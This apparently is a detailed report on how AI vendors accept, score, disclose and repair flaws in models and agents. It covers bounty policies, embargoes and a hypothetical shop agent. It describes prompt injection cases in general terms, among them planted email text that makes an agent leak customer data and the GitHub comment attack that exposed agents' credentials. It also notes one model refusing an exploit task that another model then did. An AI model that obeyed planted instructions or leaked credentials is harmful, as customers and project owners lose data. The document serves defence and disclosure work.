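Outsiders can see how vendors make these decisions only if the vendors publish their rules. The fullest study of those rules is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), by three researchers at the University of Edinburgh. It covers 264 vendors, each counted once, from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research company. The sample includes model developers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of training infrastructure, but not companies that merely put a chatbot on their website.

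The researchers searched three bug bounty platforms, security.txt files (a standard way for websites to list where to send reports), the web and each vendor's own site for a reporting policy. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. About 40% ran a bounty and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 vendors offered little more than a contact address.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks. The researchers split those vendors' text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two of them independently labelled 100 random passages and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). One researcher then labelled the rest. The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, few of them before 2023.

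The policies treat different kinds of flaw very differently.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
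| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection is 10 of the 14 times that a policy took a position on it, so only about 4% of the 264 vendors explicitly accept such reports. The counts are also so small that one or two vendors could change a rate substantially. For hallucination, Piao and colleagues' summary gives 17%, but one acceptance out of seven is 14%.

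Vendors' policies most consistently accepted flaws described by their effect on the system, such as access to another customer's data, and put them in scope 29 times out of 32. Wording partly explains this, because "unauthorised access to data" already implies harm, while "prompt injection" only names a method that may achieve nothing. A finder should therefore describe what the injection did.

The reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws resemble the triage questions. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five cited trouble reproducing it. Four considered the risk low, and two argued that no patch was possible.

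Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** These vendors clarify how they handle AI reports. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage them with explanations or separate severity ratings. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists, and eight direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
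- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** They accept security reports, but their own policies don't mention AI flaws. For 49 of them, the bounty platform that hosts the policy has added AI categories to its form, so a finder can file such a report without knowing whether the vendor wants it.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** This group combines the 96 vendors without a channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports.

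The label "restrictive" is harsh, since most of the companies in this group may never have considered whether to accept reports of AI flaws. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention such flaws may still fix them. The policy of Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, didn't mention them, yet the company had patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. But a finder can't tell from such a policy how the vendor will respond.

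The sample leans towards established companies, so smaller agent vendors may well lack a reporting channel more often. Model developers did best, with only 8% lacking one. This can make it harder to report a flaw in an application built on another company's model, because the application's vendor is less likely than the model's developer to have a channel.

The study also shows that most bounties exclude much of what the public complains about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that the researchers linked to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accept such problems as vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues don't argue that more should accept them, but recommend that vendors track them through a separate safety channel. That channel would also suit the case of the shopper with the insulting email.

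### What the main programmes pay for

OpenAI runs two bounties, the older of which covers security. Its July 2024 rules excluded anything about the content of prompts and responses unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. OpenAI's reason was that model safety issues aren't discrete bugs that someone can fix directly. Piao and colleagues quote the same argument from OpenAI a year later.

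In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty, for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It explicitly covers agents, and a finder can report an attack in which third-party text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, as long as the attack works at least half the time. Piao and colleagues had classed OpenAI among the vendors with a separate, unpaid channel for AI issues, but that classification is now out of date.

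OpenAI's security bounty pays much more than its safety bounty. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says that safety reports earn at most $7,500 and that the finder has to recommend a remedy. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, gives $20,000, but SecurityWeek describes the rules in more detail. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical security flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000. OpenAI's staff may move a report from one programme to the other, so someone who hijacks an agent has a strong incentive to show that the hijack broke a security property.

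Google launched a separate bug bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection among the exclusions, which is misleading without an explanation because some injections qualify. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Longpre and colleagues add that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three, and directs reports of content violations elsewhere. Google therefore seems to exclude injections that only change what the model says.

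| | OpenAI security | OpenAI safety | Google AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | Rules July 2024, rewards November 2026 | March 2026 | October 2025 |
| Accepts | Conventional vulnerabilities, and model issues with a verifiable security effect | Hijacked agents and other plausible, material harm from agents | Changes to a victim's account or data, data leaks, theft of model parameters |
| Excludes | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, code that runs inside the sandbox as intended | Jailbreaks, harmless breaches of content policy | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, other content problems |
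| Top reward | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

Anthropic has a bounty for the jailbreaks that Google and OpenAI exclude, but on stricter terms. The undated terms of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* require researchers to apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may reveal that they take part, but they need express permission to disclose a jailbreak, even a resolved one. Google is less strict about publication and asks finders for reasonable notice before they publish. Brown and Jaycox sum up its attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence". OpenAI's security rules require confidentiality until the company authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days.

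According to Piao and colleagues, Microsoft had revised its AI bounty terms more often than any other vendor by August 2025, mostly to adjust rewards and how it evaluates reports. It publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft has extended its bounty to third-party code. Other agent vendors could usefully do the same, since much of an agent's risk comes from third-party connectors.

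Bounties also attract reports that aren't worth reading. In July, GitHub split its programme into a public scheme and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Earlier, in the first year of Google's bounty for generative AI, about one in six of more than 140 reports led a product team to act, about the same share as in Google's wider programme. That was before finders could have agents write hundreds of reports, so a small vendor that opens a bounty today should plan for the extra reading.

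### What safe harbour covers

Even finders who don't want money need to know whether the vendor might sue them. Of the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, 67% of those that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

To be protected by OpenAI's promise, researchers must use only their own accounts and test only the systems in scope. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. They lose the protection if they make threats or demand something in return for the report. The July 2024 rules extend safe harbour to research on model issues, although the bounty pays nothing for these.

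These conditions suit agents reasonably well. To show that a stranger's email can leak a customer's record, a researcher can open two accounts, use one as the stranger and the other as the customer, and never touch real data. Connectors are harder to test, because a vendor's promise doesn't bind the companies that supply them. OpenAI's safety bounty requires people who test MCP connections to comply with the terms of any third parties involved, so the researcher has to find and read those terms too. An agent vendor could help by giving researchers the same stand-in connectors that its red team uses.

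### Whether each successful injection is a vulnerability

Piao and colleagues describe one common position as "outcome-oriented". On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability that the vendor should pay to fix, whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Its supporters see little need for special rules about AI. They can also answer complaints about offensive output by pointing out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter.

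The opposing position starts from the fact that vendors already know their models follow injected instructions. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draws a related distinction between a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, and an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a feature and calls for protections around it. If susceptibility to injection is inherent in this way, the vendor learns nothing new from the hundredth successful prompt.

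Michael Bargury's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) takes this argument furthest. Bargury co-founded Zenity, the security firm that found the ChatGPT Workspace Agents flaw described earlier. He objects to vendors asking researchers to report successful injections privately, because this implies that sharing them publicly is irresponsible. In his view, blocking one prompt does little for users, since another will turn up, often the same day. He argues that announcing a fix does harm because it reassures customers and hides the real problem, which is that an attacker who controls an agent can do anything the agent can do.

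Bargury therefore thinks a successful injection shows how the vendor chose to balance power and risk. Customers need to see this to decide how much risk to take. He compares injections to malware. Security teams share a fingerprint of each new malware sample as quickly as possible so that everyone can look out for it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system.

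The malware comparison is the weakest part of the argument. A malware fingerprint, or hash, lets defenders recognise a file without giving anyone the file, whereas publishing an injection gives everyone the attack, which anyone can reword to avoid a filter. Attacks that work against the strongest models also tend to work against weaker ones, so a researcher who publishes one may expose the customers of companies that don't know about it. Customers of hosted agents also usually can't install a filter to block it.

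A second reply is that individual reports often lead to lasting repairs. The vendors on Willison's list usually closed the route by which data could leave, and Cursor's patch is another example. From outside, a finder often can't tell whether an injection worked because models are confusable or because the harness lacked a check it should have had, so it makes sense to let the vendor find out which before the details become public.

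Bargury accepts part of this. He thinks vendors can make risky choices without realising it, and that disclosure should concern the agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt. Zenity's own private report to OpenAI fits that rule, since it concerned a web flaw that OpenAI could fix. Both sides would probably accept a report that strangers' emails can make an agent send out customer data, but they would disagree about a report that only adds another wording of the attack to the many already reported.

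A vendor can settle most such cases by counting attack routes instead of prompts. One vulnerability would be one combination of an entry point, a harmful action and a missing control, such as incoming mail that can trigger a refund without a check on who placed the order. Further prompts that use the same route are duplicates, but are worth keeping as tests. Counting routes would also help Google, which, according to Brown and Jaycox, pays the first person to report a problem but struggles to say when two jailbreaks are the same. This method doesn't help if the only flaw is that the model obeys the attacker. In that case Bargury's argument against an embargo is the better one, because an embargo gives the vendor time to prepare a fix, and no complete fix is coming. The vendor should tell customers plainly what an attacker could make the agent do, but keep working attack text private.

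### Scoring behaviour that succeeds only sometimes

After accepting a report, a vendor has to decide how urgent the flaw is, which is harder when the attack works only one time in fifty. CVSS, the usual scoring system, doesn't record a success rate. Its current version has a setting for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, including those an attacker may need to launch several times. But this setting has only two values, so it can't distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that works once in 200 tries.

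Vendors have devised their own ways to assess reports. OpenAI's security bounty starts with a rating from a standard list kept by the bounty platform Bugcrowd, then adjusts it for likelihood or impact. Google assesses impact and probability separately, according to Piao and colleagues. OpenAI's safety bounty instead sets a threshold for hijacking attacks, the 50% rule.

The threshold saves staff a lot of work because they can check a claim in a few tries, but it is a poor guide to danger. An attack that works 5% of the time falls far below the threshold, yet a criminal who can send the shop's agent a hundred free emails would expect about five successes. A few tries also give only a rough estimate of an attack's true success rate. If staff try an attack ten times, one with a true rate of exactly 50% will succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of such tests, and one with a true rate of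 30% will succeed at least five times in about 15% of them. A vendor that uses such a rule should state how many attempts it makes and waive the rule when the harm is severe.

A better method is to record the harm from one success separately from the success rate, and then estimate how many attempts a real attacker could make. Suppose an injection gets the shop's agent to pay a false £50 refund 2% of the time. An attacker who sends 100 emails can expect two successes, for a loss of about £100. If the same injection leaks the whole customer list instead, a second success adds almost nothing to the harm, so the shop should consider the chance of at least one success. If the attempts are independent, that chance is about 87%, so the vendor should not rate the leak as minor just because most attempts fail.

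The vendor partly controls how many attempts an attacker can make. If the harness accepts only five emails a day from each sender and alerts staff when it blocks a suspicious tool call, an attacker may never reach a hundred. The vendor can lower its rating for this, as long as the limit is on by default for every customer and an attacker can't get around it by opening new email accounts.

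## Disclosing a flaw in a model that many products share

Suppose a researcher testing the lamp shop's agent finds that planted text phrased a certain way makes the agent email other people's order details to a stranger. The harness is working as designed. The researcher tries the same phrasing on two other companies' agents built on the same model, and both leak data too.

The researcher has the usual jobs of coordinated disclosure: work out what is affected, tell whoever can fix it, agree on an embargo, make sure customers have some protection in the meantime, and publish. All of these are harder with a shared model because nobody has a full list of the products that use it, and the company that can retrain the model usually can't change what each agent is allowed to do.

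### Working out what is affected

A researcher who suspects a model-level flaw should first check that the fault is in the model. Running the same harness with a different model, then the same model in a different harness, usually shows whether the model or the harness is the cause. The researcher then has to test to find out which products are affected, because there is no faulty code to look up by version, as there is with an ordinary bug.

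Products that run different models can also fail in similar ways because their default configurations are similar. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own code repositories. The three vendors had shipped similar defaults, and any organisation that used them in an automated workflow could have the same weakness. Safer defaults would help in such cases, whichever model was running.

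Testing every product is impractical. An attack that works 5% of the time takes 59 attempts to check with reasonable confidence, so forty products would take 2,360. Many of those attempts would be attacks on live services whose owners never gave permission. Testing the models directly is easier, because many agents depend on a few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* makes this point about evaluation generally, but adds that companies disclose too little about how they deploy agents for others to build valid model-level tests of them. A product might run an older version of the model, or have a control that stops the attack, such as a block on outgoing email. A researcher's list of affected products will probably include some safe ones and miss some vulnerable ones, so it should separate the products they tested from those they only suspect.

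### What the report should contain

A developer can't do much with a message that its model leaks data. For a flaw in a model that agents use, a usable report contains:

- the exact model and version, and the date of the test, since a developer may retune a model without renaming it
- the access route (the developer's website, its programming interface or another company's product)
- the tools and permissions the agent had, and any approval step that was on
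- the number of attempts and successes on each model, including models that resisted
- what the attacker gained, with session identifiers so that the developer can find the events in its logs
- who else has the report, and when the researcher means to publish

The tools matter because a product that has no way to send mail can't leak data by email. From the counts, the developer can work out how many tries it needs before it can dismiss the report.

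Existing forms often leave out the last item, whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first. Among the reporting systems in that study, only those of Google and CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, collected it.

### One report for several recipients

Researchers who found flaws affecting several AI developers had asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them. They often needed to report a flaw in several places, each with its own form. For the FLARE-AI study, the team compared 12 reporting systems: two from OpenAI, one each from Anthropic, Google, Mozilla, MITRE, CISA and CERT/CC, three public databases of AI flaws and incidents, and a reporting framework from the OECD.

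| Feature | Result among 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Allows anonymous reports | 3 |
| Has a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Coordinates with other organisations | 8 |
| Total number of fields | From 7 (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (MITRE's) |
| Required fields | From 4 (OpenAI's security form) to 18–20 (CISA's) |

The figure for coordination probably overstates how much organisations coordinate, because it counts any that have a process for sharing reports, even if they rarely use it. The study found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

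Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including academics, AI developers, incident databases, coordinators and bug bounty platforms. Some security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had found. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail.

The resulting form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It opens with three yes-or-no questions that determine which other fields appear: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question blocks the submission and shows how to reach the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

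The researcher then selects the affected models. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it. The researcher chooses among them, and the site sends the report through each recipient's programming interface or official email address. It can also convert the file into the format a recipient already uses. By default the site keeps no copy, and a researcher who prefers to send the report personally can download it. The person who found the lamp shop's flaw could therefore use one form to notify the model's developer, a rival developer whose model also failed, and a coordinator.

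Nobody has yet shown that this increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and the experts came mainly from North America and Europe. The form fields listed in the paper also include none specifically for an agent's tools, so the researcher has to describe them in free text. A bigger gap is that Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuned models and through dependence on another company's programming interface. The lamp shop's vendor rents its model through such an interface. FLARE-AI can get a report to the model's developer, but someone still has to tell the vendor.

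### When to tell agent vendors

Whoever finds the flaw should usually tell the model developer first, because the developer can confirm the flaw and change the model. They could tell agent vendors at the same time, once the developer has confirmed the flaw, or only on publication. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends giving all affected vendors as much information as possible, as soon as possible, and notes that it is hard to be fair when some get advance notice and others don't. It also advises companies to set up a channel to their downstream vendors before they need one, because improvising one during a case is slow and error-prone.

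A developer that sells access to its model has billing records, but these may not show which customers have built agents. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it may not know who is running the model. CERT/CC treats publication as a way to find vendors that nobody can identify in advance.

Agent vendors can act on early notice of a flaw in a model because they can restrict their agent's tools without changing the model. In conventional software, early notice may be of little use to a downstream vendor that has to wait for someone else's patch. The model's developer therefore has good reason to tell agent vendors as soon as it has confirmed the flaw and found a control that stops the harm. For example, it can warn them that text planted by an attacker may make the agent email private data, and recommend holding outgoing mail for approval. Most vendors don't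 need the attack text to apply that control. Those that want to test their own product could get the text separately, under tighter conditions.

### What a neutral coordinator does

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which sells neither models nor agents, checks a report, decides whether to take the case, contacts the vendors and negotiates a publication date. It can keep the finder's name from the vendors, which is useful to a researcher who fears a lawsuit. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, if the original vendor doesn't reply, the centre alerts downstream vendors before it publishes.

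CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also covers two problems that are likely when products share a model. If it is unclear which vendor should assign a CVE identifier, CERT/CC can assign one itself. If a vendor disputes the finding, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement alongside its own assessment.

It doesn't decide who is right, though. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes adapting the usual process to flaws in general, which it defines as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of this approach at the DEF CON hacking conference, where an independent panel mediated disputes over reports. Such a panel could help when a developer insists the model behaved as expected.

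CERT/CC now accepts reports from FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC staff and an AI security response team review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure among developers, vendors and integrators. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI project, points out that someone who finds a problem in one model isn't looking at every other company that might share it. CERT/CC has so far published little about such flaws. Judging by their titles, the 15 newest entries in its *Vulnerability Notes Database* in late October 2026 all concerned conventional software.

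Developers could also warn each other through industry bodies. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, had contributors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, among others. It produced common attack categories and overall results, which competitors can share easily. Details of a rival's unfixed flaw are more sensitive. The organisers of the late-2025 attack contest, for example, evidently didn't give developers the attacks on competitors' closed models. The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural place for large developers to exchange such details privately, but a warning that stayed among its members still wouldn't help the lamp shop.

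### A disclosure to seven companies

One disclosure of a model-level flaw to several vendors has a public timeline. It covered two jailbreaks, found by different people, that each worked on several AI services with almost identical wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by one and seven by the other, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

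| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | CERT/CC notifies Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| 18 March | CERT/CC notifies Meta |
| 27 March | DeepSeek sends a statement |
| 8 April | CERT/CC notifies X |
| 25 April | CERT/CC publishes its note |

The first five companies had 50 days' notice before publication, and X had 17. The note gives no notification date for Microsoft, although Copilot is on both lists.

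The outcome is hard to judge. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but its note includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. DeepSeek's entry for the first jailbreak is "Not Affected", but the note also lists DeepSeek among the affected services.

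The version of the note for automated tools is even less useful. The only status CERT/CC records in it is DeepSeek's "not affected", with a warning that such notes mainly identify vendors, not specific products, so a customer's scanner would find no affected product to match. The disclosure did give several competitors the same publication date and public description, which separate reports probably wouldn't have done. But a customer couldn't use it to find out which model versions were safe.

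CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own. A flaw that leaks customers' data would put more pressure on everyone, but two more serious cases suggest that companies would still move at different speeds. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from by-products of a system's operation, such as timing. The researchers notified 28 model providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to fix it or never answered, and the researchers published in November anyway.

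In the other case, the security firm Trail of Bits found that some graphics processors left data in memory where another program could read it, including parts of a language model's responses. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure among the main chip makers, and later Google, Microsoft and other software companies. Vendors asked for more time, so Trail of Bits moved publication from 11 December 2023 to 16 January 2024. Apple didn't engage until three days before publication. Neither case involved a model's learned behaviour, so companies could act without retraining a model, yet coordination took four to five months.

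### How long an embargo should last

Standard embargoes vary in length. Zenity, the security firm that found the ChatGPT Workspace Agents flaw, allows 90 days in its *Coordinated Disclosure Policy* and won't use a reporting channel that requires a non-disclosure agreement. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, has no fixed deadline.

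| Policy | Time before publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw, later if a technical standard must change |
| Zenity | 90 days, or when a fix comes out | Extensions at Zenity's discretion |
| VulnCheck | 120 days to fix the flaw or publish an advisory | VulnCheck's own customers may get details early |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline, usually with the vendor's consent | Without consent if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor is unlikely to act |

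These policies can conflict when several companies share a flaw. If one company insists on publishing early, CERT/CC suggests either shortening the embargo for everyone or telling that company later than the rest.

Adding companies also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company that knows about the flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it in any given week, independently of the others. Two companies would keep the secret for four weeks about 92% of the time (0.99^8), but forty companies would do so only about 20% of the time (0.99^160). The 1% is invented, but the risk does grow with the number of companies, which is why CERT/CC recommends considering shorter embargoes for large cases.

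AI agents have strengthened the case for short embargoes because they can find a flaw from very small clues. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes what happened to Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after maintainers shared a patch for discussion, a website was receiving automated probes for the same kind of flaw, which Madhavapeddy was used to seeing after a few days. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that his own agents could work out the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. One developer's safeguards therefore don't protect an embargo if another capable model will do the task.

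Independent discovery is also becoming more common. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something worth investigating. Attackers can use the same tools as the people filing these reports.

Embargoes haven't shortened to match. Researchers at the security firm Wiz used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. In the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, they reported the flaws on 24 August 2026, and patches came out on 21 October, 58 days later. PHP's security team did not acknowledge the report for the first 28 days. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's remedy as faster patching and release.

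Some maintainers are considering giving up on embargoes. In a message archived by Openwall (2026), Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any vulnerability that a language model had helped to discover, which would make secrecy pointless. A reply on the same mailing list, oss-sec, argues that this depends on how the flaw was found. A flaw found by a small model on a desktop computer is much easier to rediscover than one that took a leading AI company's large-scale search. This seems the better rule, and a researcher can apply it by reporting roughly how much effort the discovery took. A second independent report is stronger evidence that others can find the flaw, and CERT/CC advises vendors to reconsider the embargo when they get one.

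The evidence from 2026 is limited because it comes mostly from open-source projects, where anyone can read a proposed patch, and because a probe is not a successful attack. A closed model has no public patch to study, but once attackers hear that planted text can make the model send email, they can set an agent to try thousands of phrasings. Nobody seems to have measured how long that takes.

The length of an embargo should depend on how long it takes to give customers some real protection. For the lamp shop's flaw, retraining the model might take months and still not remove the problem, while adding an approval step for outgoing mail might take a few days. Two or three weeks would be a reasonable target, with CERT/CC's 45 days as the usual limit. A longer embargo needs a specific reason, such as a repair with a firm date and no sign that anyone else has found the flaw.

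### Protecting customers during the embargo

The model developer can filter the known attack out of requests to its own service and watch for accounts that try it. The filter doesn't protect vendors that run downloaded weights on their own machines, and an attacker may get past it by rewording the text. Agent vendors therefore also need controls on what the agent does. The lamp shop's vendor could have the harness hold any email that would send order details to an address not on that order.

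The vendor also has to avoid revealing the flaw before the embargo ends. An urgent message telling every customer to switch off outgoing mail would be a strong clue to what the flaw is. A vendor that hosts its own agent can change the harness for everyone and explain why only when the embargo ends. This is a silent fix for a few weeks, which is defensible only if the vendor does explain it afterwards. Changes that only customers can make are harder to keep quiet. If they can't wait, the vendor and the finder should probably bring publication forward.

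VulnCheck's customers have an obvious reason to like its policy of giving them details early. But when many products share a model, the policy leaves everyone else exposed to a flaw that more people now know about. Stanley raises another risk, that of using a language model to write the patch or the advisory during the embargo. If an engineer pastes the report into another company's coding assistant, that company also receives the details of the flaw.

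### What to publish when no complete fix exists

If the developer can't remove the flaw, the researcher can publish everything, publish only the class of flaw and the ways to limit it, or wait.

Waiting for a complete fix before disclosing is the weakest choice, because prompt injection may never have one. It also leaves customers relying on vendors for warnings they have little reason to give. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid bounties for reports of flaws in their agent integrations, but didn't assign CVE identifiers or publish advisories to warn people using vulnerable versions.

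Full publication lets every vendor test its own product, including vendors nobody thought to notify, and lets other researchers check the claim. It also puts pressure on companies that ignored the report, as several did in the Whisper Leak case. But when many products share a model, one piece of text may work against dozens of them on the day it is published, and attacks on strong models often work on weaker ones too. The researcher can send the text privately to vendors and testers, who are the people able to use it to defend products.

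Publishing the class of flaw and the mitigations is usually the best compromise. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), for example, divides its evidence into two sets. The public set contains the test method, scoring rules, summary results and prompts with the dangerous details removed. The restricted set contains the full transcripts, which go only to affected providers, who can use them to test repairs, and to peer reviewers under confidentiality. Reviewers and providers can also get a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the restricted files.

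*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that known jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses across eight openly available models from 11.08% to 18.65%, and that role-play and template attacks were among the most effective. It takes a similar approach to disclosure, withholding the prompts, templates and code but keeping the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. A small agent vendor with no security team may not count as trusted and so may never get access, although its product may be one of the easiest to attack.

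The evidence about rumours is a serious objection to this compromise. If an attacker's agent can rebuild the exploit from a rough description, leaving out the attack text may gain only hours or days. That delay is still useful, but it is so short that the notice has to include a control customers can apply the same day. The notice should name the affected models and versions, and any affected products that the researcher or vendors have confirmed. It should also describe what an attacker could make the agent do and which permission or tool to restrict. It can leave out the phrasing that triggers the behaviour, because that helps attackers far more than customers.

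If the attack text is already circulating, or attackers are using it, the researcher has much less reason to withhold it, and defenders may need it to search their logs. If a vendor has refused to act, the researcher can name the vendor and the missing control without publishing the attack. The text may need to stay restricted even after the developer has replaced the affected model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies of the old model, and they will keep running.

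## Repairing an agent and telling customers

In the lamp shop's case, planted text can make the agent email other people's order details to a stranger. The vendor can use one or more of seven kinds of repair. They differ mainly in whether they close the attack route or only make an attack less likely to succeed. A repair closes the route if the details can't get out no matter what the model does.

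### Closing a route or lowering the odds

| Repair | At the lamp shop | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | The model's developer trains it on similar attacks | Lower odds, in products that move to the new version |
| Adding a filter | A detector scans incoming mail for planted instructions | Lower odds, until an attacker finds wording that gets through |
| Changing the instructions | The system prompt tells the model to treat emails as data | Lower odds, mainly against simple attacks |
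| Requiring approval | An employee checks each outgoing email | Lower odds, depending on how carefully the employee reads |
| Removing a permission | The agent can no longer send mail | A closed route, at the cost of the feature |
| Redesigning the data flow | The session that reads a stranger's email can't see other customers' orders | A closed route, if the data has no other way in |
| Changing the documentation | The manual advises customers to restrict outgoing mail | Nothing until a customer acts |

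Lowering an attack's success rate can still be very useful. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, and a new filter cuts that to 0.5%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails now has about a 39% chance of at least one success, down from more than 99%. Sending 1,000 emails brings the chance back above 99%. Needing ten times as many emails may deter someone who types each one, but not someone who sends them with a script.

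Retraining has similar limits. Saved attacks succeeded far less often against GPT-6 Astra than against its predecessor, but some still worked. New instructions are probably the least promising of the repairs that act on the model. In its guidance on agents that handle code, Microsoft recommends clear instructions about which text to distrust, but treats them as an extra layer that reduces noise and blocks simple exploits.

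The vendor should therefore close the route first if it can do so without ruining the product, then use the other repairs for whatever risk remains. Vendors often start with a filter or a new line in the system prompt instead, because these are quick to ship and break nothing.

### Three agents on GitHub

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a code repository, such as a stranger proposing a change or reporting a bug. Many projects use it to run AI agents that review the change or answer the report. On 15 April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that made three of these agents reveal the project's credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. Guan first found the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and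 Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the same kind of attack on agents from Google and GitHub.

All three agents could run commands and access credentials, and they read text that outsiders could write. Guan describes demonstrations and names no victims. Whether a given project was at risk depended on its settings. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, but some projects override this. An attack on GitHub's agent also required someone on the project to assign the attacker's request to the agent.

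The dates come from press reports. According to The Next Web, Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and paid in November, and GitHub paid in March 2026. The other two dates below come from a less established source, VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
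| Credentials exposed | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Gemini API key | Four, including GitHub tokens |
| Timing | Reported October 2025 | Fixed October to November 2025 | Reported February 2026 |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
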